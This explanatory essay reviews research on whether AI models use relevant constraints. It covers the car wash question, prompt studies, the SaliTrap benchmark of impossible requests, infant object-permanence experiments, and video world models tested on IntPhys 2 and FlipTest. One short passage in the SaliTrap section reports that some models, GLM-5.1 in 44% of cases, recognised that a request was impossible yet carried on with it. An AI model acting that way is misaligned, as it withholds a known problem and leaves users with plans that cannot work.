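A better prompt might be enough to make a model use relevant information it already has. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away. The main addition to the prompt was STAR, a method in which the model writes down the situation, task, action and result.

| Added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
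|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The task step seems to have made the difference. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as a trip for the person in the three wrong ones. STAR made the model state the goal before choosing how to travel, but added no new information. With the facts about the user but without STAR, the model gave only six right answers, even though those facts included that the car was parked in the driveway.

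STAR's benefit was easily lost in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo added STAR to the much longer instructions of InterviewMate, an interview coaching system. With the short STAR prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts. With the long instructions, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Those instructions also included a direction to lead with specifics, and in one attempt the model began with "Short answer: Walk" before correctly explaining that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

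Jo also never asked about an errand for which walking was right, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. The CORE-100 team checked for this by giving four models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1) three kinds of instruction: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04. Six combinations lowered selectivity, though most of these drops were too small to be statistically reliable.

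In a further test, the team told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions where the constraint applied barely changed, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to answer as if the constraint always applied. The team could detect this harm only because the questions were paired.

The results for GPT-5.4 are the most informative, because all its errors on questions with an active constraint involved presence. None of the three instructions, including one to list the necessary conditions, raised its accuracy on those questions by more than half a percentage point. A general reminder to check the conditions was not enough, at least for this model. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered every question with an active constraint correctly, so the instructions could not improve its accuracy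 there. The team did not try the instructions on Sonnet 4.5, so Jo's large gain may be real for that model.

### Is the question ambiguous?

Defenders of the models object that the question is unclear because it does not say where the car is, and the car might already be at the car wash. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive also implies that both are possible, so a cooperative listener may look for an interpretation in which both are.

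*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, replies with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. If a speaker mentions no unusual circumstances, a listener should assume the usual ones, in this case that the user is with the car and the car can be driven. A model could instead ask the user to clarify, but Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, thinks a model that kept doing so would quickly become annoying.

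The models' explanations are mostly evidence against the objection. If the models had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, some of the explanations should have mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.5's may have done so, since it advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash. But most of the wrong answers in Wunderlich's trial were about the short distance, saving fuel and the environment. Jo's result with the parked car also shows that Sonnet 4.5 often failed even when the prompt stated where the car was.

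Still, the questions are harder when the constraint is left unstated. When CORE-100 added a clause that stated it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. These gains show that the models could often use the constraint once it was stated. At least four out of five people had chosen the same answer without the clause, so the gains are not evidence that the original wording was ambiguous.

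The objection therefore applies somewhat to the viral question, which more than a quarter of people answered "wrongly", but much less to CORE-100. A single ambiguous question is also weak evidence. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle without this ambiguity: Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. GPT-4 was right almost every time with some numbers of siblings and almost never with others, although the reasoning is the same, so testing only one version could have greatly overstated or understated its ability.

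### Newer models

Later models often answer the original question correctly. Opper put it to six models in *I want to wash my car*, and all six chose "drive", but one, Sonar Pro, cited coverage of the car wash test. The IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky said that the example no longer worked because models had learned it. Nezhurina and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they gave a small Llama model extra training on their sibling puzzle, and it went from almost no right answers to a strong score.

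Memorisation is unlikely to explain all the successes. Wunderlich published the 53-model trial within days of the question going viral, which left little time for anyone to train a model on it. The five models that were right every time probably inferred the answer from other information in their training data.

Giving a model time to reason usually helps. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) collected 89 answers from consumer chat apps between March and May 2026, 34 of them wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". By May it answered correctly. Horrocks scored only the first answer in each run, so individual results could be due to chance.

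The newest models in any of these tests still failed often on less familiar questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that cannot work. The requests include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres underwater, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passed only if it pointed out the impossibility and did not carry on with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the items, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. None of the tests described here include the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still fail in this way.

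Some models recognised that a request was impossible but went along with it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases, more often than it refused. When Wu and colleagues removed the original task and asked about the relevant fact directly, models could often supply it.

SaliTrap's scores overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because its designers rewrote questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones it failed. Every item also contains an impossibility, so a model that objected to everything would pass. The improvement that Wu and colleagues report from better prompts therefore needs the same paired check as Jo's.

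A model's performance also depends on the format of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. In CORE-100, a model chooses between two actions, one of which meets the constraint. In SaliTrap, it receives a request for help with a plan that cannot work, and has to reject the request without being asked whether it makes sense.

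## Impossible events: surprise in infants and in video models

Tests like the car wash question require language, so psychologists studying what infants expect of objects usually measure how long the infants look instead. The method, called violation of expectation, compares surprise at an impossible event with surprise at a matched possible one. AI researchers have adapted it for models that learn from video.

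### The drawbridge experiment

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed 21 infants a wooden screen that swung like a drawbridge from lying flat on one side to lying flat on the other, and back again. They repeated this until the infants looked for only half as long as they had at first. Then they placed a yellow box behind the screen.

In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped where it would touch the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it produced the illusion.

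The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already tired of it and the shorter swing was new. If they had forgotten the box once it was hidden, the shorter swing should have interested them more. Baillargeon and colleagues inferred that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. A second group showed no overall preference when the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path.

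This contradicted the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they don't think of hidden objects as still existing. Baillargeon and colleagues thought that these infants fail to search because they can't yet combine two actions, lifting the cloth and grasping the toy.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. The average looking times in seconds were:

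| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| About 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| About 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, tired of the screen quickly | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, tired of it slowly or not at all | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The youngest infants showed no preference as a group, and Baillargeon divided them into quick and slow only after looking at the results. That would be weak evidence by itself, but another 24 infants, who saw a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, showed the same pattern.

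On Baillargeon's reading, infants assume that the hidden box stays where it was, which is something like the logicians' law of inertia. They also use that assumption to predict what the screen will do, whereas Dennett's R1 failed to draw a similar inference from the fact that the bomb was on its wagon.

### Core knowledge and its critics

Elizabeth Spelke and others explain such results by core knowledge, a small set of innate or very early systems for representing objects, numbers, space and the like. On this view, infants don't have to learn that objects continue to exist and move along unbroken paths. Baillargeon left open the possibility that infants are instead born with a way of learning this quickly from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of and behind things.

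The main criticism is that infants may look longer for reasons other than the event's impossibility. Infants tend to prefer a familiar sight while they are still taking it in, and a new one afterwards. The impossible event contained the familiar swing, so infants who were still taking in that swing would look longer at the event even if they had forgotten the box.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied how many times infants saw the screen make its full swing before the box appeared. After three showings, infants looked longer at the impossible event, but after seven they looked longer at the possible one. The event was equally impossible both times, so its impossibility can't explain the reversal. In a separate experiment, infants who saw the impossible event from the start did not take longer to tire of it.

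This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fit all of Baillargeon's results. If infants merely preferred the familiar swing, those who saw no box should have preferred it too. The slow infants, who were presumably still taking in the swing, should have preferred it most, but only the quick ones did. However, Baillargeon's account doesn't explain why four extra showings should reverse the preference.

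The cause of infants' longer looking is still hotly debated, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, a later paper on surprise in adults. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, infants looked longer when one object had secretly replaced another, but they looked about as long at an object that was merely new. Looking time is therefore an uncertain guide to whether an infant has registered something as impossible or only as new. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* bases the finding in its title on pupil size rather than looking time.

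### Prediction error as surprise

With a machine, researchers can calculate surprise directly. They give a video model the first part of a clip, have it predict the next moments, and measure how far the prediction is from what the clip shows. This prediction error counts as the model's surprise, much as in the prediction-error account of the brain. For a matched pair of clips,

score = error on the impossible clip − error on the possible clip

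The score is the model's prediction error on the impossible clip minus its error on the possible one. A positive score counts as correct, and guessing would be correct half the time. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall and comes out the other side in one clip but never reappears in the other. If the model's error is 0.37 for the first clip and 0.42 for the second, the score is 0.05, which is correct. Subtracting the errors helps control for some scenes being harder to predict than others, since grass waving in the background would raise both errors equally and cancel out. Some researchers compare probabilities instead of errors. *PhiZero* (2026), for example, counts how often a model gives the possible clip the higher likelihood.

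A pair of clips can still contain a shortcut, since balls that vanish may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, therefore use four clips for each scene. One of their scenes shows a ball rolling down a path:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| Bricks in the way | Impossible | Possible |

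A model that always has a larger error when a ball changes course gets one pair right and the other wrong. As with other minimal pairs, a model can score above 50% only if its error depends on whether the bricks are there.

### LeCun's proposal and V-JEPA

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine can learn to understand the physical world by watching video, provided it predicts in an abstract internal code rather than in pixels. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. In a video of a box on a windy road, it is predictable that the box will stay put, but not where each leaf will blow. A model that has to predict every pixel must use much of its capacity on the leaves. A model that predicts in its own code can leave them out and keep predictable things such as the box's position.

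LeCun's approach falls between two older ones. One gave the machine hand-built representations of objects in three-dimensional space, like a video game's physics engine. The other built in nothing and trained the machine to reproduce future images. LeCun keeps the abstraction of the first but has the machine learn it. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun also worked at the time, make a related case in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). They argue that models trained to predict the next word or pixel suit creative tasks but include too much detail and miss what matters for planning.

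The proposal also addresses the relevance problem, because training selects which details the code keeps. But training keeps details because they are predictable, and an unpredictable detail can matter a great deal.

Researchers at Meta built a video version called V-JEPA. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program hides large blocks of a video clip, in the same places from beginning to end.
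2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers, which are the internal code.
3. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, turns the full clip into code. This supplies the right answers for the hidden blocks.
4. Another network, the predictor, uses the code for the visible part to estimate the code for the hidden blocks.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimate and the answer.

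The error is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. If the estimate is (0.5, 0.2) and the answer is (0.7, 0.1), the error is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The system could cheat by giving every clip the same code, since the predictor would then always be right without having learned anything. The slow copy helps to prevent this. After each round its weights become

new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × encoder

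With α at 0.998, the copy moves only 0.2% of the way towards the encoder at each update, so changes to the encoder affect the answers only slowly.

To test V-JEPA for surprise, researchers hide the later frames of a video instead of blocks within it. The model receives the first frames and predicts the representation of the ones that follow. It needs no further training and no examples of impossible events.

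### From 98% to near chance

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) reported that V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, an older set of simple computer-generated scenes. V-JEPA scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to state in words which clip was impossible.

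Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video, mostly tutorials on subjects such as cooking, was right more than 70% of the time on each property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn to understand intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

The IntPhys result shows that a network can pass such a test without anyone programming in the concept of an object, but it is weaker evidence about infants. Training repeated the 128 hours of video until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years, more than any infant could have seen. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks on solidity, the principle that one solid object cannot pass through another, which the drawbridge experiment relied on. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may need to handle objects itself.

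It is also unclear whether V-JEPA's error responds to physics at all. An object that vanishes and reappears elsewhere breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces an unusual pattern of movement on the screen. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) separated the two by flipping videos or running them backwards. Flipping a video left to right leaves its physics intact, but turning it upside down makes things fall upwards. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and backward videos but not for left-right flips, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, the pattern was reversed, which is hard to explain if the score came from understanding physics.

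Bordes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, built *IntPhys 2* as a harder successor. It has 1,012 main clips with realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and moving cameras. Models that had done well on the first test did little better than guessing:

| | First IntPhys | *IntPhys 2* |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
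| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

The comparison with people, if anything, favored the models. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. People judged each clip without a matched clip to compare it with, although each human answer was the majority view of three people.

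The table also fits poorly with LeCun's claim about pixels, since Cosmos nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the first test. Although Cosmos predicts in a compressed code, Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel predictor because the code is designed for rebuilding the picture.

*IntPhys 2* suggests that memory is one reason for the drop. Its objects stay hidden for longer, and some of these models handle only 16 frames at a time. If the frames are close together, the model may no longer have a record of an object by the time it should reappear. If they are far apart, the object's movement between them is hard to follow. A model with a longer memory might therefore do much better without learning any more physics.

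Another possible explanation is that the models learned from the wrong videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50% on *IntPhys 2*. In the same study, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52%, and the version trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. In the examples that Su and colleagues examined, the models' errors rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible clips, so whether an answer was right depended on a tiny difference.

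Every model scored so close to 50% that the test can't show which kind of video is better to learn from. The 472 hours of children's video are also only a partial record of infancy. A baby awake for ten hours a day reaches that total in under seven weeks, and the recordings began at six months, when the children were already older than Baillargeon's infants. Su and colleagues suspect that the models do poorly partly because they can't act, whereas children see what happens when they push and drop things.

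All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't settle what the video models of late 2026 can do.

### Where the surprise occurs

A total surprise score doesn't show which part of the picture the error came from. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared each impossible clip with its possible twin and marked where and when the key object differed. They then calculated the surprise score over the whole picture (the global score) and over only the marked places (the local score).

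One of their models was a V-JEPA trained on another collection of children's head-camera video. Its results on 150 pairs were:

| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score right | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of the 66 pairs that a normal test would mark as correct, the model's error at the violation was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one.

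Averaging the error over all patches can produce a correct global score even when the model's response to the violation is wrong. V-JEPA divides each frame into 196 patches. Suppose the error for the impossible clip is 0.03 lower in each of the four patches where the violation occurs, which is the wrong direction, and 0.001 higher in each of the other 192. The total difference is −0.12 + 0.192 = 0.072, so the global score is positive and counts as correct. Small errors in the other patches can also outweigh a strong, correct response in those four.

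A model can have a higher prediction error on the possible clip than on the impossible one if it keeps no record of hidden objects. When a ball rolls behind a wall, such a model will predict an empty path on the far side. That prediction fits the impossible clip, in which the ball never comes out, better than the possible clip, in which it does. Xu and Cai similarly suggest that movement in the possible clip may raise its error, but they have not tested this.

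The 28.7% figure is not a good estimate for video models in general because it comes from an early stage of training, when the model got only 44% of the pairs right by the global score. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50%, and the scores had agreed just as often before training began. The model that Su and colleagues trained is a more telling case. On pairs about whether objects move along continuous paths, it was right about 80% of the time by the global score but only 54% by the local score. A larger V-JEPA model did better by the local score on the same pairs, getting 73% right compared with 68% by the global score.

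Error outside the marked places can be relevant. The code for each patch also carries information from the rest of the frame, so a violation in one corner could raise the error elsewhere. But a model that is right only because of the background is relying on a shortcut.

### Prediction error without a matched clip

These results bear on the earlier suggestion that a system trained to predict video could have detected the Marines under their cardboard box. Prediction error measures how hard an event was to predict, not how anomalous it was. The paired test hides this difference by subtracting the error on a possible clip. A system watching a traffic circle has no such clip for comparison, so it has to raise the alarm whenever the error passes a fixed threshold.

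Suppose a model's error is 0.20 for a still box on a calm day, 0.25 for a box that creeps along by itself, and 0.50 for trees in a high wind. In a paired test of the two boxes, the model is correct because its error is 0.05 higher for the creeping box. An alarm set at 0.40 would go off for the trees but miss the creeping box, while one set at 0.22 would detect the box but also go off on every windy day. Bordes and colleagues found that models performed closer to chance when they classified clips singly than when they compared pairs.

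Engineers can reduce the problem by using the highest error in a clip instead of the average, so that long uneventful stretches don't dilute a brief violation. Garrido and colleagues found that this worked better for single clips. But a bird flying past the camera can also produce a brief, high error. A local score would exclude the bird, but Xu and Cai could calculate one only because they had a matched clip to determine where to look. Without that clip, the system needs another way to identify which errors matter.

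## The box at the table's edge: reading the future from the present

Researchers can also test a video model without showing it anything impossible, by giving it one picture and having it generate what happens next. In one such picture, a cube 20 cm wide rests near the edge of a desk with its centre of mass 2.9 cm inside the edge, so it will stay there. In a second, nearly identical picture, the cube's centre of mass is 2.9 cm past the edge, so it will tip and fall.

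In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave pictures like these to 11 video world models, which predict how a filmed scene will continue. The test included 15 simulated pairs with the box, and no model got any of them right.

### Pairs, controls and sweeps

FlipTest has 1,680 pictures and 25 tasks. Luo and colleagues built ten of the tasks in a physics engine, which is software that calculates how objects move. The other 15 use everyday scenes, mostly edited photographs and synthetic stills. The outcome of each task depends on a single quantity, such as how far an object overhangs, how steep a slope is, or whether a ball is narrower than a pipe.

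The prompt describes the scene and names the possible outcomes. For the simulated box, it also mentions that the result depends on how far the box overhangs. The model therefore only has to read the relevant fact from the picture, whereas R2D1 had to find the relevant fact among thousands.

The test has three levels. The lowest consists of 300 minimal pairs, with one picture on each side of the tipping point. A model could pass some of these by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture changes, so the middle level adds controls. In a control group, four pictures might show the box with its centre 6 cm inside the edge, 2 cm inside, 2 cm past and 6 cm past. Each step moves the box by 4 cm, but only the middle step changes what will happen. Luo and colleagues calculate

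selective sensitivity = change rate on the middle step − change rate on the outer steps

where the change rate is how often the model's prediction changes. A model that never changes its prediction scores 0, and so does one that changes it at random. CORE-100 used a similar subtraction for questions like the car wash one.

At the highest level, a sweep of 30 pictures takes each scene across the tipping point, with most of the pictures close to it. This shows where a model's prediction switches and how sharply. The controls and sweeps use only simulated scenes.

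Each model generated one video per picture. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then judged which outcome each video showed, regardless of physical realism. A video in a pair counted as correct only if both judgments matched the true outcome, and the pair counted as correct only if both videos were correct.

### Eleven scores below chance

Tossing a coin for each picture would get 25% of the pairs right. The models' pair scores were:

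| Model | Real scenes | Simulated scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 25.3% | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 24.7% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 22.7% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 22.0% | 5.3% | 13.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 17.3% | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| VPP2 | 14.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 11.3% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
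| LingBot-Video-MoE-30B-A3B | 10.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B-I2V | 9.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The models did worse than a coin mainly because they usually generated the same outcome for both pictures. If the box falls in both videos, one video is right but the pair is lost. Let q be the share of pairs for which a model shows the same outcome twice, and r the share of the remaining pairs that it gets the right way round. Then

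pair score = (1 − q) × r

For a coin, q and r are both 0.5, which gives 25%. For the 11 models together, counting only pairs where the judges agreed and both videos were clear, q was 0.89 and r about 0.59 on simulated scenes, which gives about 6%. On real scenes, q was 0.72 and r about 0.85, which gives about 24%.

The models must have picked up something from the pictures of real scenes, because r was higher there. When a model predicted two different outcomes, it usually had them the right way round on real scenes, but only slightly more often than chance on simulated ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar cues, such as a cup visibly hanging over a table edge. But the models did best on a task about whether one cup would fit inside another, which depends on the cups' relative size, and they solved 53% of those pairs on average. The paper's subtitle, "Video World Models Fail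 to Learn the World State", is therefore a little too strong for the real scenes.

It fits the simulated ones well. In the control groups, selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and no model's score reliably differed from zero. The models changed their predictions about as often when the box had moved harmlessly as when it had crossed the tipping point. In the sweeps, the three video models that Luo and colleagues tested were at most 6 percentage points more likely to show the event past the tipping point than before it.

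Larger and more specialised models did little better. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7%, compared with 10.3% for its Cosmos-Predict2.5. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with extra training in reasoning, had the same average as the original.

This failure would also make a model poor at noticing anomalies. Suppose a camera films a box that stays still with its centre well past the edge of a desk. A person would look for whatever was holding it up, but a model that predicts that boxes stay wherever they are would detect nothing unusual. The same weakness would be a problem in a simulator for self-driving cars if the simulator generated the same future for a shallow flood and a deep one. Luo and colleagues did not test Waymo's simulator or V-JEPA, which does not generate pictures.

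### The same pictures, answered in words

The models failed even though the pictures contained the information needed to predict the outcome. To check that the pictures weren't too similar to tell apart, Luo and colleagues showed the control groups to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words instead of generating a video. It changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of those that didn't, for a selective sensitivity of 0.46.

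They then tried a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in three ways. In the simplest, it looked at the picture and answered. In the second, it worked as a coding agent, writing and running a program that measured the picture, then answering from the measurements. In the third, it also rebuilt the scene in a physics engine and ran the simulation.

| How Gemini 4 Argon answered | Real pairs right | Sweep pictures right |
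|---|---|---|
| By looking | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| By measuring | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| By measuring and simulating | over 91% | 98.1% |

By looking alone, the model beat the best video model on real pairs by 56 points. Its errors clustered near the tipping point, where it was right only 38% of the time, and within each task they tended to be in the same direction. For example, it wrongly predicted that 42 blocks resting on a slope would slide. When it measured, it made none of those errors, and its only three mistakes in 480 sweep pictures involved seesaws that were almost perfectly balanced.

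FlipTest has no human scores, so we don't know whether people would do better than the model that only looked. They would probably also struggle when the deciding difference was a few millimetres.

### Perceiving, predicting or drawing

To generate the right video, a model has to perceive the state of the scene, such as how far the box overhangs, predict how it will change, and render the result. An earlier system called Visual De-animation had a separate component for each step, but a video model does all three in one network, so it is hard to tell which step caused an error.

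To test rendering on its own, Luo and colleagues stated the true outcome in the prompt, such as the box tipping over the edge and falling to the floor. The average pair score of Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved too, so the models can often render the right future when the prompt states it. Only one of the two judges marked these videos, but this probably made little difference, since using that judge alone in the original test would have raised the model's score on real pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. Even with the outcome stated, the best model failed on over a quarter of the pairs. Some of those failures may be marking errors, because the other judge matched human labels on only 79% of a sample of 600 videos.

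The simulating agent had to write down a prediction from its measurements before it ran the physics engine. Running the engine changed the prediction in only 4 of 761 runs and improved it in three of them. Once the agent had measured the overhang, predicting the outcome was easy, because a box falls if its centre of mass is past the edge. However, each FlipTest task depends on a single factor, and an engine might help more in a scene where many objects collide.

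Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state and only secondarily at drawing. The evidence that drawing is the lesser problem is good. It is less certain that the main problem is reading the state, because a model that is told the outcome doesn't have to perceive the scene or work out its dynamics, so the improvement can't show which of the two was failing. The agent's success shows that the dynamics were easy for Gemini 4 Argon, which could have learned about centres of mass from text. A video model might encode the overhang but fail to predict the fall, much as vision-language models encoded a dog's fifth leg and still answered "four". A linear probe like the one used on the dog pictures could help settle this.

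### A physics engine in the head

Measuring turns a picture into explicit quantities, such as the positions of the box and the edge. Some cognitive scientists had long argued that people's understanding depends on such representations. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) contrast pattern recognition with building a model of objects and causes, which people also use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan.

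Their main argument is that simulation is more flexible than pattern recognition. Someone who can judge whether a tower of blocks will fall can also say what would happen if some of the blocks were glued together, or made of lead, or if someone bumped the table. A simulator handles each question by changing a setting, while a pattern recogniser may need new features or new training every time. Lake and colleagues cite PhysNet, a Facebook network that matched people at judging pictures of real block towers. It needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement, for towers of two to four blocks.

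The account of human judgement that they favour comes from Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. Joshua Tenenbaum worked on both papers, so they are not independent of each other. The proposal is that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which works roughly like this:

1. Perception supplies an approximate three-dimensional model of the scene, with each object's position, shape and weight.
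2. The mind runs the model forward several times, moving the objects slightly each time to allow for errors in perception, and sometimes adding a small push.
3. The share of runs in which something happens determines how likely it seems.

Suppose a person sees a box whose centre is 1 cm inside the edge of a desk, and the typical error in judging its position is 2 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 31% of the runs will place the centre past the edge, and the box will look precarious. If the centre is 4 cm inside, only about 2% will, and the box will look safe.

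Battaglia and colleagues tested the proposal by asking 13 people whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. People's average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the simulated engine's but only 0.64 with exact physics, and people were right just 66% of the time. One tower stood, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small displacement would have toppled it. Both the people and the engine rated it as very likely to fall.

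With its main settings unchanged, the engine also predicted which way people thought towers would fall. It matched their answers well when some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and when people had to say which colour of block would fall off a bumped table. The variation in people's answers suggested that each judgement used only three to seven runs. Rules based on visible features, such as tower height, matched people's answers less well in every experiment.

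An older theory holds that people do rely on learned rules. In an example from *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too. For a single box, a rule like this works about as well as a simulation. But the physics-engine account covers many different questions with one mechanism, whereas the rule theory needs a new rule for each.

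But Battaglia and colleagues gave their engine the true positions of the blocks, with some random error added, so it never had to find them in a picture. Finding the positions was most of the difficult work in FlipTest. The measuring agent spent 80% of its time on it, and the physics engine added almost nothing. FlipTest therefore supports the proposal's use of explicit objects and positions much more than its use of simulation.

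### Marcus's case for symbols

Lake and colleagues took no position on whether a machine should learn these representations or have them built in, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model must contain explicit, structured knowledge of space, time, causality and objects, which a program can retrieve directly and reason with. On this view, V-JEPA's internal code is just another network that nobody can interpret. Marketplace (2025) reports that Marcus thinks people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems.

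Marcus recommends a neurosymbolic design. A neural network recognises patterns, and classical programs, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules, help with planning and reasoning. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call this the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a robot experiment at Tufts University that used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that was new to the system, it still succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely.

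The result shows that a planner can extend a rule to a longer problem much better than those networks could. But the Tower of Hanoi is a microworld with a few fixed rules, and symbolic programs have always done well in such settings. FlipTest is broader and arguably supports Marcus's case more, since measuring raised Gemini 4 Argon's sweep score from 74% to 99%.

### A trained model that builds its own structure

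The same result also supports an objection to Marcus. The measuring agent was a trained neural network, and nobody programmed it with a model of boxes, slopes or seesaws. It learned what to measure in training and wrote its own measuring program for each picture. If a network can build an explicit structure when a problem needs one, people may not have to supply it in advance. Even without tools, Gemini 4 Argon was right on most real pairs, so a trained network can read much of the physical state directly.

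Marcus would count the agent as a point in favour of symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he classes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, partly because a model that runs code uses a symbolic system for some of the work. That description is reasonable for the measuring agent too, since its programs had explicit, named quantities and relied on image-processing tools that people had written. But if such a system counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that people must program in rules about the world becomes much harder to defend. The agent needed explicit structure to be accurate near the tipping point, but it supplied the knowledge of physics itself.

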